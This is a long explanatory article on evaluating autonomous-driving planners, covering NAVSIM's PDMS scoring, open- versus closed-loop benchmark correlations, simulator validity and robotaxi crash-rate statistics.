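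In practice, varied behaviour still tends to score well, because no model can predict a recording's exact speeds and distances in a single run. One version of Wayformer scored 0.421 when its 32 runs differed and 0.338 when they were identical.

Waymo has since changed the score, for instance by adding red-light violations, so recent results are not comparable with those from 2023. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a page that collects published results, lists SMART-R1 first with 0.7858 on the 2025 version. The next five results are within 0.0014 of it.

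The realism score was designed for traffic, but researchers also apply it to driving policies, as in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). It measures driving ability poorly. People sometimes drive distractedly and crash, so perfectly realistic traffic has to include some collisions, which a good driver should avoid. Montali and colleagues warn that entries designed to avoid all collisions may leave out this kind of human error. The recordings contain few crashes, so avoiding collisions mostly raised the score in the competition, but an unusual manoeuvre that prevents a crash would still count as improbable.

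### How much do drivers differ?

All three repairs would be easier to judge if researchers knew how differently people drive in the same situation. The more drivers differ, the less fair it is to use a single log as the reference. If they differ only a little, the repairs would hardly be worth making.

Logs from public roads can't directly show whether more reference drives would make the comparison fair. Waymo's *Sim Agents* points out that road users may act differently from the same starting point, but that "we only ever record one future for each history". The realism score therefore compares a model's whole range of behaviour with a single example of human behaviour in each scene. Over many scenes, it can show that a model is too uniform or too erratic, but not what other drivers would have done in a particular scene.

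The tolerances in RFS do not measure human variation either. They are based on those of an earlier forecasting benchmark, and Waymo widened the tolerance along the road because depth is hard to estimate from cameras. The ratings show that some scenes have more than one good option, since the second- and third-best plans range from excellent to unsafe. But labellers were asked to pick plans that differed, and a forecasting model proposed those plans, so the ratings do not show how often real drivers would choose each one.

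A driving simulator could provide the missing figure, which is the error one human gets when another human is the reference. Thirty people could each drive the same 100 scenes from the same starting positions, and researchers could average the ADE between every pair of drivers in each scene. Planners on Waymo's dataset now have errors of around 2.6 metres over five seconds. If two people typically differ by that much, reducing the error further would not be evidence of better driving.

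## Does scoring safety and progress instead of similarity solve the problem?

Extra reference drives and human ratings still score a plan by how close it is to something a person did or approved. *NAVSIM* scores what would happen to the car if it followed the plan. This removes most of the penalty for safe plans that differ from the human's. But the test covers only four seconds, the model cannot react during that time, and the recorded human drive still affects the score.

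### Four seconds of simulated driving

A single test has five steps:

1. The software gives the model one recorded moment, with images from eight cameras, lidar scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right.
2. The model returns one plan for the next four seconds.
3. A controller steers a simulated car along the plan. The simulation is a map with the outlines of road users, so it needs no artificial camera images.
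4. The other road users repeat their recorded movements.
5. The software scores the result.

The model receives no new input after the first step and cannot revise its plan. Yang and colleagues therefore classify the method as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

The PDM Score (PDMS) is named after the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed. Its formula is

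$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions the car causes | 1 for none, 0.5 for hitting an object such as a traffic cone, 0 for hitting a road user |
| DAC | Whether every corner of the car stays on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
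| TTC | Whether the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, if it kept its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
| EP | Progress along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve | 0 to 1 |
| C | Whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits | 1 or 0 |

A safe, comfortable plan with a progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.917. If a plan hits another car, NC is 0, which makes the score 0 however much progress the plan makes.

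In the earlier example of the box in the road, a plan that steers away early enough can now score 1, whichever side it steers to. The plan that drives into the box, which mean squared error ranked first, has an NC of 0.5 and a TTC of 0, so it scores at most 0.5 × 7 / 12, or about 0.29.

The score also penalises delays less. Starting one second late at 10 metres per second added 10 metres to the displacement error. Over four seconds, the late car covers 30 metres instead of 40. If 40 metres is the most that PDM-Closed could safely cover, the late car's progress is 0.75 and its score is 0.90.

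Driving without cameras no longer works well either. The developers removed scenes in which a car could score above 80 out of 100 by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a network that received only the car's motion and the driving command scored 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar.

### Does the score predict driving?

*NAVSIM* compares PDMS with closed-loop scores for 151 planners, including simple rule-based planners, variants of PDM-Closed and neural networks. Each planner drove for 15 seconds at a time in the nuPlan simulator. Within each of the five types of planner, PDMS correlated more closely with the closed-loop score than did nuPlan's open-loop score, which depends on distance from the human driver's recorded path.

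*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison of 83 planners over eight-second drives. A safety-and-progress score for a single plan correlated at 0.83 with the closed-loop score. Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with it.

Some of this agreement is built in, because PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop formula and both tests check for the same faults in scenes from the same dataset. The planners also ranged from one that never changes speed to the best planner on nuPlan, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation. However, displacement error was tested on the same range of planners and still failed to agree with the closed-loop scores.

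In *NAVSIM*, the correlation was also higher when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. Over 15 seconds, the two collision-related terms, NC and TTC, were harder to predict than progress, comfort or staying on the road.

### More rules, and an exemption

The first version of the score does not cover traffic lights. Dauner and colleagues tried to include them, but labelling errors often made the human driver appear to run a red light. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) argues that the original terms leave out part of what driving involves and could lead to unsafe behaviour. It adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans.

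NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

DDC covers driving in the wrong direction, TLC covers traffic lights, and LK covers lane keeping. HC checks comfort given how the car was already moving, and EC checks that the plan does not change abruptly from one moment to the next.

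Cao and colleagues added an exemption. If the human driver scored 0 on a term in the same scene, the model gets 1 on it, whatever its plan does. This prevents labelling errors from lowering the model's score. It also allows for sensible exceptions, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle.

However, the exemption makes the score depend on one driver's choice again. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and a model plans to cross the centre line and pass it safely. If the recorded driver did the same, the exemption applies and the plan can get full marks, but if the recorded driver waited behind the van, the same plan can score 0. If the recorded driver ran a red light, a model that also runs it loses no points for it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety".

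*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from before and after a correction to the exemption in the scoring software. The correction raised the score of the paper's own planner, also called CLOVER, from 87.2 to 90.4, and that of a rival, SparseDriveV2, from 86.7 to 90.1. Both increases are more than six times the gap between the two planners.

### Views from beside the recorded path

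The second version also tests whether a model can continue from a position the human never occupied, using a method Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. Before testing any model, they reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render camera images from about a dozen positions around the place the human reached after four seconds. The positions are spaced 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road.

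The model first plans from the real images, and the simulation follows that plan to its endpoint $\hat{x}$. Other vehicles now react to the car, while pedestrians still repeat the recording. The model then makes a new four-second plan from each rendered position $x_i$. If the first plan scores $s_1$ and the later ones score $s_2^i$, the result is

$$s = s_1 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

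Positions close to the endpoint count most. The default σ² is 0.1, so with distances in metres, if one position is 0.5 metres from the endpoint and the only other is 1 metre from it, the closer one gets about 98% of the weight. So a model that drifts half a metre towards the kerb is judged mainly on how it continues from there.

This raised the correlation with closed-loop driving from 0.83 to 0.89. It used an average of 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second closed-loop test needs 80. These figures are for a version of EPDMS that leaves out traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans, because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support those terms.

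Moving the car exposed weaknesses that the rendering did not cause. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, but 44.2 from the displaced positions.

The method works better for small errors than for decisions that differ from the human's. A car that changes lanes when the human didn't ends up about 3.5 metres to the human's side, at least 1.5 metres beyond the nearest rendered position. The second half of its score is then based on positions the car would not have been in, possibly between two lanes.

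Many papers also report EPDMS without this second half, although Cao and colleagues advise against doing so. The difference can be large. CLOVER scored 90.4 on single plans in the standard test scenes and 48.3 on a harder set of scenes with the rendered views.

### Eight designs on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the published PDMS of eight designs with their published Driving Scores on Bench2Drive, which runs in a different simulator, CARLA.

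| Design | No collisions (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

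The rank correlation with the Driving Score is 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collisions alone. The same paper found no significant relationship between displacement error and the Driving Score among seven models.

SafeDrive is the main exception, ranking third by PDMS but fifth by Driving Score, despite having the best collision score of the eight. The paper's explanation is that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points in CARLA for being slow. That is doubtful because, according to the paper, the scoring rules behind these figures leave slow driving out of the Driving Score, and because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both drove better in CARLA.

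With only eight designs, the correlations are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. Leaving out just SafeDrive raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. Collision scores also varied little, from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The results therefore do not establish that progress scores predict driving performance better than collision scores do.

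The results come from several papers, and the designs differ in their image-processing networks, sensors and training data. NAVSIM uses real recordings and Bench2Drive uses simulated ones, so a row generally describes two networks of the same design, trained separately. The high correlation is evidence that a design with a good score on one benchmark tends to score well on the other, but it does not show that a particular network's PDMS predicts how that network will drive.

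A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) scored five planners that receive exact information about their surroundings, and they ranked in the same order on PDMS and Driving Score. Two rankings of five planners would match by chance only once in 120 times.

### A weaker result in CARLA

Aich and colleagues found a lower correlation, at most 0.61, when they calculated the score for their 82 TransFuser variants in CARLA. This was the highest correlation for any of the older measures they tested.

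The researchers suspect that the score relies on unrealistic assumptions about how other road users react. Route length may also contribute, since their routes were about ten times as long as those in Bench2Drive. Another difference is that their models were all variants of one design. The study does not separate these possible causes, but it shows that a correlation measured on nuPlan may not hold elsewhere.

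### Many good plans in one scene

Ang and colleagues designed CLOVER around the fact that a plan close to the recorded path can break the rules, while one further away can score well.

The first case follows from the strict limits in the formula. If the human drove 10 centimetres from the edge of the road, a plan shifted 20 centimetres towards that edge crosses it, so its PDMS is 0 even though its displacement error is only 0.2 metres. Ang and colleagues looked for such limits when preparing their training data. For each scene, they generated 261 candidate plans with different speeds and sideways shifts, and scored up to 180 of them. Where a small sideways shift lowered the score by more than 0.25, they added a plan between the two so the model could learn where the limit was.

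The planner was then trained on up to eight different high-scoring plans per scene, as well as on the human's path. It now proposes 64 plans and picks one. Over 12,146 scenes, an average of 32 plans scored above 0.95. The six best plans in a scene were on average 1.75 metres apart. If one of those six were the recorded drive, the other five would have an average displacement error of about that much, although the benchmark rates all six almost equally. Planners in the earlier comparison on Waymo's difficult scenes differed by only 0.18 metres.

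These figures measure how many plans satisfy PDMS, and probably fewer are safe and lawful. The formula has no traffic-light term, so a plan that runs a red light loses no points if no recorded car is in the way. The figures also do not measure how often human drivers would choose each plan.

### Where the expert remains

PDMS does not measure how closely a model's trajectory matches the human's, but the human's driving still determines much of the test. Each scene starts at the position and speed the human had reached. A model that would have slowed down earlier has to plan from a higher speed than it would have chosen. If the human was already braking, the recorded acceleration gives the model a hint to brake.

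The human's drive also supplies the route. NAVSIM derives the command from the map by checking whether the route's centre line lies more than 2 metres to one side 20 metres ahead. This reveals less about the human's path than the nuScenes command, which depends on where the human's car went. But NAVSIM counts progress only along that route, so the model gets no credit for taking another sensible way to the destination.

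In the first version of NAVSIM, the other traffic repeats its recorded reactions to the human driver, so a car that slowed down to let the human merge also makes room for the model. The score ignores most collisions from behind, which avoids penalizing cautious plans for being hit but also means that needless hard braking carries little risk of a penalty.

The developers also used the human's drive to select the scenes. They removed every scene in which it scored below 0.8, mainly to exclude labelling errors. This guarantees that each remaining scene has at least one good solution, but it may also remove situations that people handle badly.

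### Level with the human

By 2026 the best models had caught up with the human's score. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists DriveZero, which learned without human demonstrations, at a PDMS of 94.8, the same as the human's. On the extended score, *SimWAM* (2026) lists the human at 90.3 and CLOVER at 90.4. The separate terms show that drivers with equal scores can drive differently.

| Driver | No collisions | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
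|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| CLOVER | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

The human lost points almost entirely for progress. The maximum progress score is based on how far the program PDM-Closed could get with exact knowledge of the map and every road user's position, so a person who drives a little more slowly than the program scores below 100. DriveZero caused a collision in about 1% of its plans, or more than a hundred test scenes, while the human caused none, but it made up for the lost points by making more progress.

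The formula lets a model trade a considerable amount of safety for speed. A plan with DriveZero's average progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.971, compared with the human's 0.948. A model could therefore hit another road user in about one plan in 40 and still match the human's score, if all its other plans scored 0.971.

The human's perfect safety record does not measure human ability either, because the test excludes any scene in which the human collided or left the road. In the unfiltered training data, the human scored 99.4 for avoiding collisions and 97.0 for staying on the road. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of these failures to faulty labels.

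Training can also target the score directly. CLOVER includes a network that learns to predict each term of the formula, and it chooses the plan with the highest predicted total. If it always chose the best of its 64 plans, it would score 99.4, far above the human driver. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at predicting the formula. The refined model DiffusionDriveV2 scored higher than its original on NAVSIM but drove worse in BridgeSim, so such gains may not carry over to driving.

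Even without that problem, scoring a four-second plan that starts from a position the human reached doesn't test most of what a driver has to do. The planner DrivoR has a PDMS of 93.7, about one point below the human's, but it completed only 13% of the turns when Gao and colleagues let it drive the car in AlpaSim.

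## Is closed-loop testing itself a valid measure of driving ability?

The case against open-loop scores relies on closed-loop results, so the validity of those results needs testing too. Closed-loop tests are good at exposing serious failures, such as leaving the road at a simple turn. They are less reliable for ranking planners of similar ability, because the scores also depend on the simulated traffic, the scoring rules and the software around the model. Crash rates on public roads avoid most of these problems but can take hundreds of millions of miles to measure.

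### Replaying the human

One way to check a simulator is to give it the path from a recorded human drive, as if a planner had produced it. A competent person drove that path without trouble, so one would expect it to score close to the maximum.

On nuPlan, the replay scored 94 out of 100 when the other cars also repeated the log, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored about the same, at 93. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the six lost points to the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifts off the path it should follow. Speeding by the human drivers may explain some of the rest, because nuPlan also scores compliance with the speed limit.

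With reactive traffic, the replay scored 80 and PDM-Closed scored 92. The replay repeats a path the human chose to suit the recorded traffic, but the reactive cars move differently. If the human merged behind a van and the simulated van drives more slowly, the replayed car runs into it, whereas a person driving would have braked. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that PDM-Closed drives better than people.

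PDM-Closed's score also shows a gap in the test. The planner scores above 90 even though it never changes lanes, which would be a serious limitation on many journeys. It stays in its lane because its attempts to change lanes often ended in collisions while the car was between the two.

HUGSIM scores driving from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues found that the human replay scored 0.88 in scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. The 0.88 suggests that the reconstruction, the controller or the scoring rules lower the score of even a good drive. The 0.15 reflects scripted traffic that the replay cannot avoid. HUGSIM inserts vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them into the car under test. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), some of these vehicles pass through other vehicles before reaching it.

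If every scenario counts equally, the replay's overall score is about 0.29, while the models WA-JEPA and garage each score 0.46. Yet the replay passed 88% of the turns on HUGSIM, compared with 68% for WA-JEPA and 51% for garage. The overall score mostly measures how a model reacts to scripted traffic, so it depends little on whether the model can turn a corner.

On Odyssey, the replay failed 11% of turns without touching anything. In those turns, a corner of the car crossed the edge of the drivable area by up to 0.78 metres, but the map places that edge 1 to 6 metres inside the kerb.

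Gao and colleagues conclude that a replay is not a human baseline, and that getting one would require several people to drive the same scenes in the simulators. Until that is done, a score of 0.46 on HUGSIM is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how an attentive person would score.

### The other cars

Neither replayed nor reactive simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed cars as too aggressive, because they ignore the car under test, and nuPlan's reactive cars as too passive. The reactive cars keep strictly to the centre of their lanes, and pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Objects can also appear suddenly in front of a planner that drives faster than the human did.

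nuPlan's reactive cars follow the rule-based driver model IDM, which is also one of the tested planners. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, warn that this may give the IDM planner an "unfair advantage". In their results, its score rose from 73 in replayed traffic to 76 in reactive traffic, while the learned planner Urban Driver slipped from 68 to 67.

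The advantage seems small, however. A planner that just drives straight ahead at a constant speed gained more, from 32 to 37, although it has nothing in common with IDM. On the 2023 nuPlan challenge leaderboard, the IDM planner scored lower in reactive traffic (72) than in replayed traffic (75). It also beat the learned planners in replayed traffic, where no other car uses IDM, so the shared driver model can't explain why the open-loop and closed-loop rankings reversed.

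### Rules, software and home ground

The same model can get quite different scores on the same routes depending on the evaluation rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists results under two sets of rules for Bench2Drive. The CARLA rules multiply the Driving Score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction, so two infractions roughly halve the score. The Bench2Drive rules report speed separately and allow more time.

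| Model | CARLA rules | Bench2Drive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

VAD scores higher than UniAD under the first set of rules and lower under the second. Both gaps are smaller than the roughly 5 points by which a model's score varies between runs, so their order is uncertain under either set. Hydra-NeXt has a much larger lead, which holds under both sets.

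Models also score better on a benchmark if their developers tuned them on it. For five of the seven models that Gao and colleagues tested, the developers had trained the model or reported its results on one of the three benchmarks. These five passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. The gap was widest on AlpaSim, where the three models developed on it passed 54–76% of turns and the other four passed at most 19%.

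Developers can tune a model to a test without training it on the test scenes. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the lane-keeping software openpilot to full driving, acknowledges that its developers used their AlpaSim test to choose the training recipe, the rules for running the model and the version to submit. Repeated choices like these fit a model to one simulator's cameras, controller and route commands.

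Closed-loop scores also depend on details of the setup. UniAD scored 0.119 on AlpaSim without the part of its network that processes the car's own motion, and 0.213 with it. Gao and colleagues also had to correct several faults in the benchmark software. For instance, HUGSIM's controller limited its calculations by clock time, so a busy computer could change the result of a drive.

Even within one simulator, different measures of good driving can give different results. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of only 0.44 between the distance covered towards the goal and the distance driven between infractions. A car that stops halfway without breaking a rule scores well on distance between infractions but badly on distance towards the goal. Codevilla and colleagues therefore advise using several measures.

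### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can differ from the road in its images, traffic and physics. Aich and colleagues, who tested models on small physical vehicles as well as in CARLA, note that the simulator has no potholes or uneven brick surfaces, which strongly affect real driving. They warn that simulated results do not always predict real-world results.

Researchers can check a simulator's images separately. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that generates camera views from real recordings. The two planners tested, UniAD and VAD, had no worse open-loop results with the rendered images than with real ones. This is a weak check, because in an earlier study VAD's open-loop error rose only slightly even when its images were blank. Both planners also still detected the objects around them accurately in the rendered images, which is a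 stronger check.

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same policies in a simulator and on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator in which a neural network generates the camera views as the car moves. Xiaomi ran six versions of its own driving policy in it and compared the results with tests on real vehicles. The rankings matched for the two faults the paper reports, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. The paper does not explain the minus signs, which may mean that one test counted faults and the other awarded points.

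With only six versions, the 95% interval for the strength of the first correlation is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.99. The versions also came from one company, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator would rank different companies' planners correctly.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares individual events in simulation and on the road. Its researchers took intersections, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy and recreated each in simulation. They replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the policy drive for eight. Measures such as distance from the lane centre and from the nearest road user correlated highly with the same measures from the real car. However, eight seconds leaves little time for the simulated and real drives to diverge, and the study tested one policy rather than ranking several.

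A simulator can be useful even if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient. *Sim2Val* combines a few real events with many simulated ones, and uses the events that have both results to correct the simulator's bias. If real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ and simulated runs are plentiful,

$$\text{variance with simulation} \approx (1-\rho^2)\times \text{variance from real events alone}$$

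With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its original value, so 100 real events provide as much information as about 526 would without simulation. With a correlation of 0.4, they provide only as much as 119 would.

### Counting interventions and crashes

Researchers often measure how far a test car with a safety driver travels between disengagements, which are moments when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. This distance depends heavily on the route and the driver's caution, and in the Estonian road tests it also varied from day to day. A safety driver may also take over because the car has chosen a safe manoeuvre that the driver did not expect, in which case the car is again being judged by one person's choices.

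A driverless robotaxi can be judged by its crashes. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and compares their crash rates per million miles with those of people driving in the same areas. The rates include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
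| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to 3 crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for that small count, about 9, is far below 58.

Differences in reporting make the comparison harder. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage or injury, but by a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. If it does so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, compared with 82% lower after the correction.

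The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

These are a company's figures about its own product, although the crash data are public. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal reports for the robotaxis and state police records for human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS puts the reduction at 68% in *Waymo's driverless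 cars crash less often than people* (2026), but says that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception.

The standard in all these comparisons is the crash rate of many human drivers over billions of miles, so a robotaxi doesn't have to do what a human did. A car that passes a parked van on the left and one that waits behind it count equally if neither crashes. Crash rates miss other faults, such as blocking traffic or braking so often that passengers feel sick.

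### How many miles are enough?

Suppose human drivers have λ crashes of some kind per million miles. If a car is exactly as safe as they are, the probability that it has no such crash in m million miles is

$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

This falls below 5% once m exceeds about 3/λ, so a car that has driven that far without a crash is very probably safer than people. A car that does crash, but less often, needs more distance. If its true rate is lower by a fraction d, the 95% interval around its crash count will typically exclude the human rate once

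$$m > \frac{3.84\,(1-d)}{d^2\,\lambda}$$

For a car that is 20% safer, d is 0.2 and the distance is about 77/λ. The table uses an assumed rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers, which is roughly the US rate. The other two rates come from Waymo's benchmark.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no crash | Miles to show a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
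| Fatal | 0.01 | 300 million | 7.7 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 370 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 20 million |

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to establish a 95% reduction in serious crashes, but it would need about 100 million more to establish a 20% reduction. Developers also change their software along the way, so the total mileage covers multiple versions, and a company may replace a version before measuring that version's crash rate.

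Crash rates are therefore little help in choosing between two new versions, so developers have to compare the versions some other way before release. Waymo uses its crash statistics as a check after deployment and decides whether a release is ready by other methods.

### Scenes that nobody can record

Closed-loop simulation can also test situations that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. Ljungbergh and colleagues took ordinary recordings from nuScenes and moved one vehicle so that the car under test would hit it in about four seconds if the car kept its speed and steering. Depending on the scenario, the vehicle stands in the lane, approaches head-on, or crosses from the side.

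Several responses can be correct. The car can brake for a stationary vehicle or steer around it, and can brake for a crossing vehicle or pass in front of it. With an oncoming vehicle, braking only softens the impact, so the car has to steer. The score depends only on the outcome:

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\cdot\max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

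Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is what the impact speed would have been if the car had done nothing. A car that halves the impact speed scores 2, and one that avoids the collision scores 5, whichever way it steers.

Average error could not be measured in these scenes because no expert drove them. Scoring a single plan on its own, as NAVSIM does, could detect a collision but would not show whether the car recovers after a late or clumsy first move.

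Ljungbergh and colleagues say that passing their benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. A car that always brakes hard could pass many of the stationary and crossing scenarios and still be useless in traffic. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. Gao and colleagues cite collisions in 89% of UniAD's runs and 93% of VAD's in tests of this kind, although both planners' paths were on average within half a metre of the human's in the open-loop test on nuScenes.
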